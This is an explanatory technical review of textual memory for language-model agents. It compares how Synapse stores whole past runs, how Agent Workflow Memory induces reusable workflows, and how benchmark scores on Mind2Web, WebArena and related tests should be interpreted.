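# Textual memory for language-model agents: abstracted trajectories, workflows and experience-informed hierarchical planning

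## How an agent's past runs become text it can use again

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model completes a task by repeatedly reading the state of an environment, such as a web page or a desktop, choosing an action, and reading the result. The backbone model, which makes these decisions, does not learn from the work unless someone retrains it. It starts every task with the same weights and whatever text the surrounding software puts into its prompt. An agent that needed forty clicks to find a refund form on Monday will therefore need about as many on Tuesday. One remedy is textual memory, in which the software keeps a readable record of earlier tasks and copies parts of it into the prompt when a new task arrives.

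Three designs from 2023 and 2024 recur in this literature. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Synapse*, gave the model whole past runs in shortened form. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, extracted recurring routines and left out the particulars. *Agent S* (2024) describes an agent whose planner and executor both use summaries of past experience. The scores in these papers come from models far weaker than those of late 2026, but the ideas are still in use. When Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, tested a new memory design on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models, their seven baselines included Agent Workflow Memory and a method that, like Synapse, retrieves past runs as examples.

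### The loop and its record

In the notation of Wang and colleagues, one turn of the loop looks like this:

$$L(q, M, o_i) \rightarrow a_i, \qquad T(s_i, a_i) \rightarrow s_{i+1}$$

Here $L$ is the backbone model, $q$ the instruction in ordinary language, and $M$ the memory, which is also text. The observation $o_i$ is the part of the environment's state $s_i$ that the agent sees at step $i$. From $q$, $M$ and $o_i$, the model produces an action $a_i$, such as a click. The function $T$ represents the environment's response. The page changes, and the new state $s_{i+1}$ supplies the next observation. The loop ends when the model issues a stop action or reaches a step limit. Most agents also see what they have already done in the current attempt, and *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes this history in its version of the formula.

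An observation can be a screenshot, a page's HTML code, or an accessibility tree, which is a text list of the elements on a screen, originally developed for assistive software. Each entry gives an element's role (such as link), its text and its properties. WebArena adds a number to each entry, so an agent that reads that element 1582 is an "Add to Cart" button can reply with a click on 1582 without knowing where the button is on the screen.

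A trajectory is the record of one attempt, consisting of the instruction followed by the observations and actions in order. Zheng and colleagues give a short example from a simulated terminal, where the instruction is to delete a file with the extension .gif. The first observation is an empty terminal, and the agent types `ls` and presses enter. The next observation lists two files, script.zip and shark.gif, and the agent types `rm shark.gif`.

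Trajectories from real websites can be very long. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 1,135 elements per recorded page and 7.3 actions per task. At one page per action, a trajectory contains roughly 8,000 elements, and a prompt may need several trajectories. Zheng and colleagues complained in 2023 that "a single webpage can consume the entire context", the context being all the text that a model can take in at once. Contexts have grown a great deal since then, so trajectories exceed the limit less often, but the model still has to process every element it receives, and irrelevant ones can distract it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that coherent work on long tasks depends on selecting what to keep, and that longer contexts alone are not enough.

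### Record, rewrite, retrieve, insert

A past run goes through four steps before it can help with a new one.

The software first records the trajectory, usually with a label for whether the attempt succeeded. An agent's own runs need this label, unlike human demonstrations, which someone has already checked. When no correct answer is available, developers can use a language model to judge success, as Agent Workflow Memory does when it learns from the agent's own attempts.

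The software then rewrites the run, often by prompting a language model. It might cut each observation down to the elements that mattered, replace "shark.gif" with a slot for any file name, or reduce the whole run to a few sentences of advice. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts memory systems by how far this rewriting goes. At one end, storage, each run keeps its own entry with minimal changes. In between, reflection adds corrections or criticism of a run. At the other end, experience, the system condenses a group of similar runs into much shorter general rules. Moving toward experience saves room in the prompt but discards detail that the agent cannot recover from the rules alone.

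Retrieval means choosing which entries the model will see. Typically, an embedding model turns each stored task description into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same with the new task and retrieves the entries with the closest lists, so a request to delete a .png file should bring back the run with the shark. Synapse uses this method. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method, grouping tasks by website, which kept each collection of workflows small. Luo and colleagues use separate symbols for the whole store and the part retrieved at a given step. This distinction is useful because only the retrieved part can influence the action.

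The software then pastes the chosen text into the prompt, either among the standing instructions or next to the task. In Agent Workflow Memory, the memory initially contains only documentation for built-in actions such as clicking and typing, and the software adds workflows to it. The model reads this text like any other and doesn't have to follow it. After the new attempt, the software can add its record to the store too, so both good routines and mistakes can accumulate.

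### Four things it is easily confused with

"Memory" covers a lot in this field, and much of it is something else.

Huang and colleagues count the notes an agent keeps within a single task as working memory, along with the current prompt, intermediate reasoning and tool outputs. An agent manages this memory when it summarises its first fifty steps to make room for the next fifty. If the software deletes the summary when the task ends, later tasks can't benefit from it.

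Facts about a user are another kind of memory. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a travel assistant remembers that its user prefers trains and wants few transfers. This helps with that user's trips, whereas a record of how to complete a railway's booking form would help with anyone's. The survey calls records of the second kind agent-centric, and they are the subject here. One database may well hold both kinds.

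Further training can also put experience into the model's weights. The experience then needs no retrieval and takes up no space in the prompt. But training takes a lot of compute and can damage what the model knew before. With text, a developer can add, correct or delete one entry without changing the model, though retrieval takes time and may return something irrelevant.

The last related approach is a library of executable code. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game Minecraft, saved its skills as programs. The computer runs a stored program as saved, whereas a model that reads a stored text routine writes each action afresh, so it can adapt the routine to a changed page but can also get it wrong. The distinction is sometimes slight. In Agent Workflow Memory, the steps of a workflow include actions written as code, but the model reads them as examples in its prompt.

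Many papers also borrow three labels from psychology. The survey by Huang and colleagues defines episodic memory as holding specific events with their context, semantic memory as holding facts and concepts, and procedural memory as holding skills and routines. Papers apply these labels inconsistently, so it is safer to compare systems by what they store and when the model sees it. The survey's own examples put a user's preferences under both episodic and semantic memory. The survey counts workflows as procedural, whereas Lu and colleagues list "workflows" and "procedural memories" separately. Agent S uses "episodic" for summaries of successful subtasks that include their actions, which could pass for procedural memory under the survey's definitions.

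### Where researchers test these agents

Four test environments, or benchmarks, supply most of the older evidence.

MiniWoB++ is a collection of small web pages with tasks such as clicking a button or completing a form. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) introduced it by adding longer tasks, looser language and randomly varying layouts to an earlier collection. MiniWoB++ pages average only 28 elements, and the tasks average 3.6 actions. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) explains that an agent earns a positive reward only for completing the whole task. Synapse reached 99.2% on 64 of these tasks in 2023, so there is little room left to measure improvement.

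Mind2Web consists of 2,350 tasks that people carried out on 137 real websites, with a snapshot of the page at every step. The agent predicts the next action from a recorded page instead of operating the site, and the benchmark checks whether the element and the operation match the recording.

WebArena gives the agent working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a platform for software development. Its 812 tasks are scored by outcome, so if the agent was told to place an order, a program checks whether the order exists. The tasks come from 241 templates, which matters for memory research because a record of one task may help a lot in solving others from the same template. The best agent of 2023, running on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

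OSWorld moves from the browser to a full desktop in a virtual machine, with 369 tasks in real programs such as LibreOffice and Thunderbird. Scripts check the result, for instance whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a success rate of 12.24% for the best model of the time and 72.36% for people. By September 2026, *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reported 83.4% for Claude Opus 5.

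The three memory designs can't be ranked by their published scores because no single benchmark was used to test all three. Synapse was tested on MiniWoB++ and Mind2Web, Agent Workflow Memory on Mind2Web and WebArena, and Agent S on OSWorld and a Windows counterpart.

### Half the steps, almost none of the tasks

Mind2Web results come in two main forms, which can differ widely for the same agent. Step success is the share of individual steps on which the agent picked both the right element and the right operation. Task success requires every step of a task to be right. In the original experiments, on new tasks from familiar websites, the model with the best step score got 52.0% of steps and 5.2% of tasks right. Synapse, running on GPT-3.5, got 30.6% of steps and 2.4% of tasks right.

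Most of the gap between step success and task success arises because an agent must get every step right to finish a task. If an agent had an independent 52% chance at each step, it would finish a seven-step task about 1% of the time ($0.52^7 \approx 0.01$). To finish half of such tasks, it would need to get about 91% of steps right. The actual task success rate of 5.2% is higher than 1%, presumably because successes cluster in the short and easy tasks. When step success is this low, even a large improvement in it adds few completed tasks. Synapse raised step success to 30.6%, from 17.4% for an earlier GPT-3.5 agent, but task success rose only from 0.8% to 2.4%, or from two to six of the 252 test tasks.

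The step score also overstates the agent's ability, because Deng and colleagues scored each step separately and supplied the correct history of earlier actions, so a wrong click never left the agent on the wrong page. But the score can understate that ability too, since it counts an action as a failure if the human demonstrator did not take it, even if it would have worked. In *ScribeAgent* (2024), for example, the agent lost credit for choosing a functionally identical element nested deeper in the page. It also tended to click on a text box before typing, where the recording went straight to typing.

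Checking outcomes avoids that problem, but the checks can still be wrong. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong, mostly because the checker rejected correct work. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't estimate how many passes were undeserved. The gap between partial and complete success also persists with stronger models. On a modified version of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% under strict scoring, according to a leaderboard of agent results compiled by Steel.dev. A claim that memory "improves performance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of score went up.

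### Three claims about text

In *Mirage-1*, a paper on an agent for phones and websites, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) group Synapse, Agent Workflow Memory and Agent S together as textual memory. They write that researchers have turned to text for its "interpretability and efficiency", but that text-based approaches are limited in processing multimodal information, which here means images as well as words. They support the praise with one citation and use the criticism to motivate their own design, which stores multimodal skills. They don't test the claims about interpretability, efficiency or multimodal limits in this passage, so all three need evidence.

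Textual memory is interpretable in the weak sense that a person can open the file and read it. It is interpretable in a stronger sense if reading it explains what the agent then does. This holds only if the agent's behaviour depends on what the memory contains, and text in a prompt can have no effect on a model's output. Researchers can test for this dependence by changing the memory and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

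Whether a memory is efficient depends on what is measured and what it is compared with. A memory might save an agent several steps per task but also add text to every prompt and require model calls to write and judge its entries. It could easily use less compute than retraining the model but more than running the agent without memory.

The complaint about multimodal information confuses the agent's input with the form of its memory. Synapse took only text as input. Agent S took a screenshot as well as the accessibility tree, but stored its memory as text. A fair test of the complaint would keep the agent's view of the screen fixed and vary only the form of its memory.

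## Abstracted trajectories: whole past runs as examples

Synapse puts complete past runs into the prompt, and the model continues a new run in the same format. In 2023, a run on a real website was too long for the prompt, so Zheng and colleagues shortened the pages in it. When a task arrives, Synapse retrieves a few stored runs of similar tasks. At each step, it turns the current page into a short observation and gives the model the stored runs, the current attempt so far and that observation. The model replies with the next action.

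### Shortening the page

Zheng and colleagues call this shortening "state abstraction". In the explicit form of this method, the prompt shows several raw pages, each followed by a short version that a person wrote, and ends with the current page, which the model then shortens. In the terminal task, the raw HTML contains nested containers, a welcome message and the date of the last login. The short version keeps the instruction and, once the agent has listed the files, their names. Shorter pages also leave room for more examples, and on one email task success rose from 52% to 100%.

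The explicit form works only if several raw pages fit in one prompt, and a page of flight search results was too long for that. For such pages, Synapse uses an implicit form, where each example pairs a task description with a short program. The model writes a similar program for the current task, and Synapse runs it on the page. If the program crashes, Synapse asks the model to shorten the page without giving it any examples.

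Besides removing clutter, this form can do part of the task itself. When the task is to book the cheapest flight, the program loops through all the flights, compares their prices and returns the lowest one in a single sentence. The agent then only has to click the button that shows that price. The prompt also explains how to read prices and durations from this page, GPT-4 wrote the example programs, and people checked their output. Some of the success on this task therefore comes from this preparation rather than from the memory of past runs.

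For Mind2Web, Zheng and colleagues reused a small model that Deng and colleagues had trained to rank page elements by relevance to the task. Deng and colleagues' agent, MindAct, considered the top 50 elements. Synapse keeps the top five from the current page and the top three from each earlier page, including pages in stored runs.

### Showing the run from start to finish

Exemplars in other agents of the time covered less than Synapse's. For the task of deleting a .gif file, RCI gave the model a written plan to list the files and then type the delete command with the right file name. MindAct showed individual steps as multiple-choice questions. A Synapse exemplar covers the whole trajectory, from the instruction to the last keystroke, including what the terminal showed before each command. The current attempt follows in the same format, ending where the model should supply the next action.

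Zheng and colleagues print a full prompt for a variant of this task, in which the agent must delete a .gpg file. The three exemplars delete a .png file, a .py file and a file without an extension. Each includes a comment before the delete command with a warning that wildcards are not allowed and that the agent must type the complete file name. The model's reply for window.gpg repeats the warning almost word for word before giving the correct command. A complete run can include task-specific rules like this one at the step where the agent needs them.

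The format also lets the model issue several actions in one reply. After the agent types `ls`, it has nothing new to read until it presses enter, so the exemplars put both actions under one observation and the model copies the pattern. In the flight task, the model's first reply contains eleven actions, from clicking on the departure field to starting the search, and its second is the click that books the flight. But the model can't see the page between those eleven actions, so if the form fills in the wrong airport, the agent will start the search anyway.

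Fewer replies leave fewer chances to go wrong, and Zheng and colleagues credit this for large gains on repetitive tasks. The success rate rose from 20% with RCI to 100% with Synapse at guessing a number, from 88% to 100% at using a spinner control, and from 58% to 98% at using an autocomplete field. Mind2Web can't show this advantage because it scores every recorded step separately.

### Choosing which runs to show

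Each entry in the memory has a key and a value. The key is an embedding of a text that describes the task, and the value contains the stored runs and the examples for shortening pages. Synapse embeds the description $q$ of the new task with the same embedding model $e$ and picks the $n$ entries $d$ with the smallest Euclidean distance:

$$\lVert e(q) - e(d) \rVert_2$$

On Mind2Web, the description consists of the website's name, its domain (such as travel) and the instruction, and the memory holds the benchmark's 1,009 training tasks. On MiniWoB++, the description consists of the instruction and the initial page, and Synapse takes a vote among the three nearest entries. If two of them come from a task about entering dates and one from a task about clicking a button, Synapse shows the model only runs of the date task.

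Synapse does all this once, before the agent acts, so the distance measures how similar two tasks look at the start. Tasks that look similar may still need different solutions.

### The results of 2023

Synapse averaged 99.2% with GPT-3.5 on 64 MiniWoB++ tasks. It had exemplars for only 48 of them, but it also succeeded nearly every time on the other 16. Those 16 were often similar to tasks in the memory. For example, exemplars from one email task helped with other email tasks that had a similar inbox. The results are therefore good evidence that stored runs transfer between variants of a task, but weak evidence about new kinds of task. Zheng and colleagues call this average human-level, but the human average in their table, 93.5%, covers 104 tasks, including many that Synapse never attempted.

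The Mind2Web results are more informative because Zheng and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time. The table shows the share of steps GPT-3.5 got right on new tasks from familiar websites, new websites from familiar domains, and new domains.

| Agent | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 17.4% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| Synapse with short observations only | 25.2% | 19.6% | 24.3% |
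| … plus complete runs as exemplars | 29.2% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| … plus retrieval from memory | 30.6% | 24.2% | 26.4% |

Averaged over the three columns, the full Synapse system beats MindAct by 9.7 percentage points. Short observations account for 5.6 of these points, complete runs for 3.0, and retrieval of relevant past runs for 1.0. Most of the gain therefore came from how Synapse presented pages and examples.

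The step from MindAct to short observations also replaced multiple-choice questions with direct generation, where the model writes the action itself. Zheng and colleagues note that multiple choice had worked better than direct generation in earlier tests, so the shorter pages probably caused the improvement, but the GPT-3.5 results don't separate the two changes. Before they added retrieval, the agent already used the same exemplars for every task, so the last row measures the benefit of choosing relevant runs over using fixed ones. An agent with no examples might have gained much more from a memory.

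### Why showing less of the page helped

Cutting the list from 50 elements to five reduced the share of steps in which it included the element the agent needed from 86% to 53%. Synapse therefore could not get the other 47% of steps right, but it still got more steps right than MindAct.

GPT-3.5 was so poor at searching a long list that an easier search more than made up for the missing targets. Averaged over the three test sets, MindAct picked the right element in 20.4% of steps, or about 24% of the 86% in which it was available. With short observations, Synapse picked the right element in 28.0% of steps, or about 53% of those in which it was available. MindAct also offered its candidates five at a time and kept asking until the model had chosen one or rejected them all, so a long list meant many questions and many chances to make a mistake.

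This trade gets worse as models improve. A model that picks the right element 90% of the time when the list includes it would be right in 77% of steps with the long list and 48% with the short one. The short list also severely limits how many tasks can be completed. If the ranking model's misses were independent, the top five would include the target at every step of a seven-step task only about 1% of the time, compared with 35% for the top 50.

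Experiments with newer models are consistent with this. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, gave agents either a page's full HTML or its accessibility tree on 330 workplace tasks. For GPT-5.1, the average prompt was about 57,000 tokens (word fragments) with HTML and 7,000 with the tree. The full HTML raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 55.8% to 73.3% at high reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 52.4% to 67.0%. Most weaker models did worse with HTML. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%, and it more often tried to use page elements that did not exist.

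The HTML included layout information that the tree lacked, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Enomoto and colleagues suspect that the stronger models used this information to avoid clicking on elements covered by others. The results also concern the current page, and old pages may need less detail. In a separate test with accessibility trees, GPT-5.1 gained 3.0 points from seeing its previous nine pages, and just as much from seeing only what had changed from one page to the next. Synapse's choice to keep less of earlier pages than of the current one may therefore suit newer models better than its limit of five elements does.

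Developers who still want to shorten pages can check what they lose with a test from *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026). The test identifies the smallest set of elements whose removal makes a task fail, then counts how often a shortening method keeps the whole set. A pruning program tuned with such sets made each step 2.2 times faster on the same workplace benchmark but kept only 84% of the original success rate.

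### Distance and its limits

Retrieval helped least where the stored runs were least similar to the new task. On Mind2Web, the average distance between a task and its retrieved runs was 17.0 for new tasks on familiar websites, 24.3 for new websites and 32.9 for new domains. Retrieval raised GPT-3.5's score by 1.4, 1.5 and 0.2 points respectively. With CodeLlama-7B, a small open-weight model, it raised the score by 1.9 and 1.0 points in the first two settings and lowered it by 0.2 in the third. Zheng and colleagues suggest that runs from unrelated domains may have misled the model. That is plausible, but three averages are too few to show much of a relationship, and changes of 0.2 points could easily be noise.

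Later work supports the general pattern with more data. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) found that memory tended to help more on datasets whose tasks were more similar to one another. For an agent that also revises its memory as it works, the correlation between gain and similarity was 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gains were large in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which the same few kinds of task recur, and small on a set of competition mathematics problems. ExpRAG, a method that simply retrieves similar past attempts, reached 59% on ALFWorld with Gemini and 74% with Claude, compared with 24% and 51% for a standard agent without such a memory.

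Tasks with similar wording can still differ in a crucial way. *STRATA* (2026) describes a test in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, where the agent had to find a living thing. A memory system called Hermes retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal. The agent followed it exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on a task that an agent without memory solved. Irrelevant runs can also do less severe harm. In the warehouse simulation of *MemTransfer* (2026), extra demonstrations of the relevant task helped an agent that used past episodes, but replacing them with histories of other tasks lowered its success.

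*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) tested whether a language model could improve on retrieval by similarity alone, using coding agents that drew on memories from other kinds of coding work. A model picked the three most helpful of 20 retrieved memories or, in a separate test, rewrote the retrieved memories to suit the task. Both methods did worse than similarity alone, probably because it is hard to tell at the start of a long task what the agent will need to know later.

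Another option is to judge a run by what happens when agents use it. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, had an agent save its own successful runs in full, and its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 73% to 89%. But some of these runs made poor examples, because the agent had succeeded in spite of bad decisions that were not worth repeating. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore gave each run $\tau$ a score:

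$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i \, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

The sums cover the tasks for which the agent retrieved the run. The outcome $o_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is how often the agent retrieved the run during that task. A score near 1 means the agent usually succeeded when it had this run as an example. A high score doesn't prove that the run helped, since a run that the agent retrieves only for easy tasks will also score well. The researchers also grew several collections of runs in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst-performing collection with a copy of the best. With these two kinds of selection, the success rate on ALFWorld reached 93%.

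### Training a model to use retrieved runs

None of these systems trained the model specifically to use past runs. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested whether such training would help. They stored complete trajectories rather than summaries. For each task, their system retrieved the two nearest trajectories and placed them in the prompt, both during training and afterwards. They trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small number of added ones.

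They divided each environment's task types into an easy and a hard group and trained only on the easy one. In ALFWorld, the easy group included cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, and the hard group included heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. The table gives success rates on 61 hard tasks for three small open-weight models.

| Method | Ministral 3-8B | Gemma 3-4B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
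|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval without training | 47.5% | 4.9% | 70.5% |
| Training without retrieval | 34.4% | 1.6% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary training, retrieval only in use | 67.2% | 3.3% | 70.5% |
| Retrieval in training and in use | 88.5% | 73.8% | 90.2% |

Gemma is the most striking case, since retrieved runs barely helped it until it was trained with them. On the easy tasks, Ministral scored 97.3% after training with retrieval, slightly below the 98.6% it scored after ordinary training. ScienceWorld was harder, and on its hard tasks Ministral scored 42.2% after training with retrieval, up from 15.6% after ordinary training, while Gemma stayed at about 6%.

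Ferraz and colleagues describe this as generalisation to unseen tasks, but "unseen" here means only that the models had not trained on the hard task types. In ALFWorld, the memory contained 1,805 runs of those types, most of them successful, produced by a scripted expert. Averaged over three random seeds, Ministral solved 91.8% of the hard ALFWorld tasks with the full memory. It solved 41.5% with only easy-task runs in memory and 30.6% with an empty memory, which is about the same as after ordinary training.

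On ScienceWorld, the model trained with retrieval depended even more on stored runs. Without them, it solved 3.1% of the hard tasks, whereas the ordinarily trained model solved 14.6%. Training with retrieval seems to have taught the models to follow relevant examples, and it may have made them worse at solving tasks without examples.

The memory does not have to be large, however. Five runs of each hard task type, 15 in total, were enough for 83.6% on ALFWorld. Runs from a larger language model worked nearly as well as the expert's, at 90.2%. Ministral improved even when its only examples were its own failed first attempts at the same tasks, reaching a 60.7% success rate on the second attempt. A model with ordinary training did not benefit from its failures and stayed at 31.1%. On ScienceWorld, failed attempts were of little or no use to either model.

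It is also unclear how often an agent should retrieve new examples. Sarukkai and colleagues did so for every decision. When Ferraz and colleagues tried this with an untrained Ministral and four runs in the prompt, success on ALFWorld's easy tasks rose from 63.5% to 70.6%, but success on the hard ones fell from 65.0% to 55.7%. They suspect that swapping examples mid-task removes the runs the agent had based its earlier actions on.

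Ferraz and colleagues could store whole runs because an observation in ALFWorld is often only a sentence or two, and a complete run adds roughly 1,300 tokens to the prompt. On the workplace benchmark that Enomoto and colleagues used, the HTML of a single page is at least 40,000 tokens long. An agent working on such websites would need to shorten the pages it stores, and these experiments don't show how much of the benefit would remain.

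## Workflow memory: recurring routines with the details removed

Different tasks can share steps. Buying cat food and checking the price of a laptop on the same website both start with a product search. A stored run of the first task contains that search, but also a delivery address and a payment, which are no use for the second. Agent Workflow Memory stores the shared steps, which Wang and colleagues call workflows, separately. It also removes details of the original task, so a search for cat food becomes a search for any product.

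### What a workflow contains

A workflow consists of a short description of its purpose and a series of steps. Each step describes the state of the page in words, gives the agent's reasoning, and specifies an action in code.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks who placed order 0130. The agent clicks on link 126 to open the list of orders, scrolls down to the order and reports the customer's name, Emma Lopez. The resulting workflow describes how to find a customer's order by its ID. One step has the action `click(order-link-id)`, with the reasoning that the agent needs to open the orders. In the last step, the state is "Order {id} is shown", the reasoning is that the agent has found the order and can finish, and the action is `stop()`. The order number and the link number have become slots, named gaps that the agent fills in on each new task.

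Workflows in the paper's appendix are less tidy. This is the one for getting travel times from WebArena's map website:

| Action | What it does |
|---|---|
| `fill('158', 'FROM_LOCATION')` | enters the starting point |
| `fill('163', 'TO_LOCATION')` | enters the destination |
| `select_option('166', 'MODE_OF_TRANSPORTATION')` | sets how to travel |
| `click('171')` | requests the route |
| `send_msg_to_user(...)` | reports the distance and time |

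A single passage of reasoning covers the first four actions, and there is no description of the page. The locations and the mode of transport are slots, but the page elements still have their numbers from the original run. The model that wrote these workflows did not always replace such numbers with slots. A workflow for browsing a shop's categories has slots for both links, but one for finding the contributors to a software project includes a click on element 311. If that number belongs to a different element on the next visit, an agent that copies the action will click on the wrong thing. A comment identifies the element as the "Contributors" link, so a careful model could still find the right number.

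### Extracting workflows from past runs

Wang and colleagues call the extraction step induction. An induction module $I$, usually a prompted language model, takes a set of past runs $\mathcal{E}$ and returns a set of workflows $\mathcal{W}$, each with a description $d_j$ and steps $P_j^d$:

$$I(\mathcal{E}) \rightarrow \mathcal{W} = \{(d_j, P_j^d)\}$$

Suppose one of the runs had the instruction "Buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver to my address". The agent may never receive that instruction again, but many shopping tasks include a product search. The model should therefore extract the search as its own routine and replace "dry cat food" with the slot `{product-name}`. The software splits the model's answer at blank lines and stores each workflow separately.

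The induction prompt is only a few sentences long and instructs the model to find sets of actions that repeat across tasks and extract each as "a commonly reused sub-routine". Each workflow must have at least two steps and should not overlap with the others. The model should give descriptive variable names to typed text, button labels and other parts that vary. It has to decide where one routine ends and the next begins, and which details matter.

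It doesn't always decide well. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same first author, examined text workflows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for a shopping website. One was described as a workflow for finding gaming accessories, although its steps applied to products in general. Another combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list, which is poor guidance for a task that requires putting the product in the cart.

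Less capable models are worse at writing workflows, though they can evidently use good ones. In *Exploring the Pre-conditions for Memory-Learning Agents*, open-weight Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models gained very little from Agent Workflow Memory, but workflows induced by a strong GPT model raised their success by 64–87%.

### Learning before the work or during it

Developers who already have solved examples, such as Mind2Web's human demonstrations, can induce workflows offline. They put all the examples from one website into a single prompt and let the model extract the workflows. The agent then uses the same workflows for every test task on that site.

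Without such examples, the agent can learn online from its own attempts. It goes through a loop for each task:

1. The agent attempts the task with its current memory.
2. A model judge examines the run and decides whether it succeeded.
3. If the judge approves, the induction model turns the run into one or more workflows.
4. The software adds them to the memory before the next task.

The judge doesn't have the correct answer, so it can approve a failed run and let a bad workflow into the memory. Induction is also harder in the online loop, because the prompt is for finding routines that several tasks share, but the model receives one new run at a time and has to predict which parts will come up again.

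New workflows can build on older ones. On the map website, the agent first learned the workflow "Find a place by its name", which enters a location in the search box and clicks the search button. When a later task asked for a zip code, the agent followed this workflow to find the place, then read the zip code from the results and reported it. The induction model turned this run into "Get the zip code of a place". The new workflow begins with the same two actions, `fill('145', {location})` and `click('147')`, and adds a message containing `{zip-code}`. It copies the search instead of referring to the older workflow, so a developer who corrects the search in one must also correct it in the other.

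Wang and colleagues describe a "snowball effect" in which simple workflows lead to more complex ones. If the agent needed the simple ones first, it should do better when easy tasks come first. The 2025 conference version of their paper tests this on Mind2Web, measuring difficulty by the number of recorded steps. The agent got 45.7% of steps right when the tasks went from easy to hard, 45.6% from hard to easy, and 45.9% in random order. The order made no real difference, but each website had fewer than 20 tasks, which may be too few for workflows to build on one another.

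### What the WebArena scores mean

The WebArena experiments used the online loop, since the benchmark has no training examples. The main baseline, BrowserGym, was then the best published agent that didn't rely on human knowledge of the websites. SteP, another agent, used 14 workflows that people had written for WebArena. The table shows task success on the full benchmark and on a smaller set with one task from each template.

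| Agent | All 812 tasks | One task per template |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserGym with HTML and accessibility tree | 23.5% | not tested |
| BrowserGym with accessibility tree only | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| SteP | 33.0% | 32.1% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 35.5% | 33.2% |

These scores date from 2024 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer, different benchmark, agents running on GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 complete 62.3% of tasks. The older scores are still useful for judging what the workflows added.

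The paper's abstract reports a 51.1% relative improvement on WebArena, a gain of 12.0 percentage points over BrowserGym's 23.5% success rate. The agent with workflows still failed nearly two thirds of the tasks. BrowserGym also received each page's HTML as well as its accessibility tree, whereas Agent Workflow Memory used only the tree. Workflows added 20.5 points over the version of BrowserGym that used only the tree, more than doubling its success rate. The 51.1% figure therefore understates what workflows contributed, at least on this benchmark.

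It is not certain which model produced these scores. The 2024 version of the paper lists a GPT-4 model from June 2023, while the conference version lists GPT-4o with identical results. This matters most for comparisons with scores taken from other papers. The comparison with the tree-only baseline is probably the safest, because Wang and colleagues ran that baseline themselves. When Wang, Gandhi and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text workflows gave a smaller gain, raising success from 32.7% to 36.3%.

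WebArena's repeated templates could explain part of the benefit. To test this, Wang and colleagues chose one task at random from each template. On these 197 tasks, workflows still added 12.7 points to the tree-only baseline, compared with 20.5 on the full benchmark. The gain was smaller mostly because the baseline did better on the smaller set. The workflows therefore helped with more than near-copies of earlier tasks, but the tasks still came from the same few websites, and many involve the same menus and search boxes.

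On the map tasks, the agent's success rate rose for roughly the first 40 tasks and then levelled off. Its lead over the baseline reached 22.5 points.

### New tasks, new websites and new domains

Mind2Web tests how well workflows transfer to new tasks, websites and domains. For new tasks on familiar websites, the offline agent used workflows from training examples on the same site. For new websites, it used randomly selected workflows from the same domain, and for new domains, randomly selected workflows from all the training domains. The online agent collected its workflows from the test tasks as it worked through them. The table shows the share of steps each agent got right with GPT-4.

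| Agent | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| Offline workflows | 45.1% | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| Online workflows | 43.6% | 33.9% | 35.5% |

The 2024 paper gives MindAct's score on new domains as 18.6%, but in Deng and colleagues' original results that is the score with GPT-3.5, and the score with GPT-4 is 26.4%. The conference version corrects the number in its main table but still reports gains of 14.0 to 16.9 points on new domains. The correct gains are 6.2 points offline and 9.1 online.

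The correction weakens the abstract's claim that the advantage over the baseline grows as the test tasks move further from the training examples. The online agent's advantage over MindAct is 7.4 points on new tasks, 3.8 on new websites and 9.1 on new domains, so it doesn't grow steadily. Compared with the offline agent, though, the online agent goes from 1.5 points behind on new tasks to 2.9 ahead on new domains. Wang and colleagues explain that old examples may cover the wrong things. For instance, training tasks on Amazon might be about buying products, while the test tasks are about applying for jobs there. Combining offline and online workflows did not help, and on new domains the combination scored 34.1%, slightly below online workflows alone.

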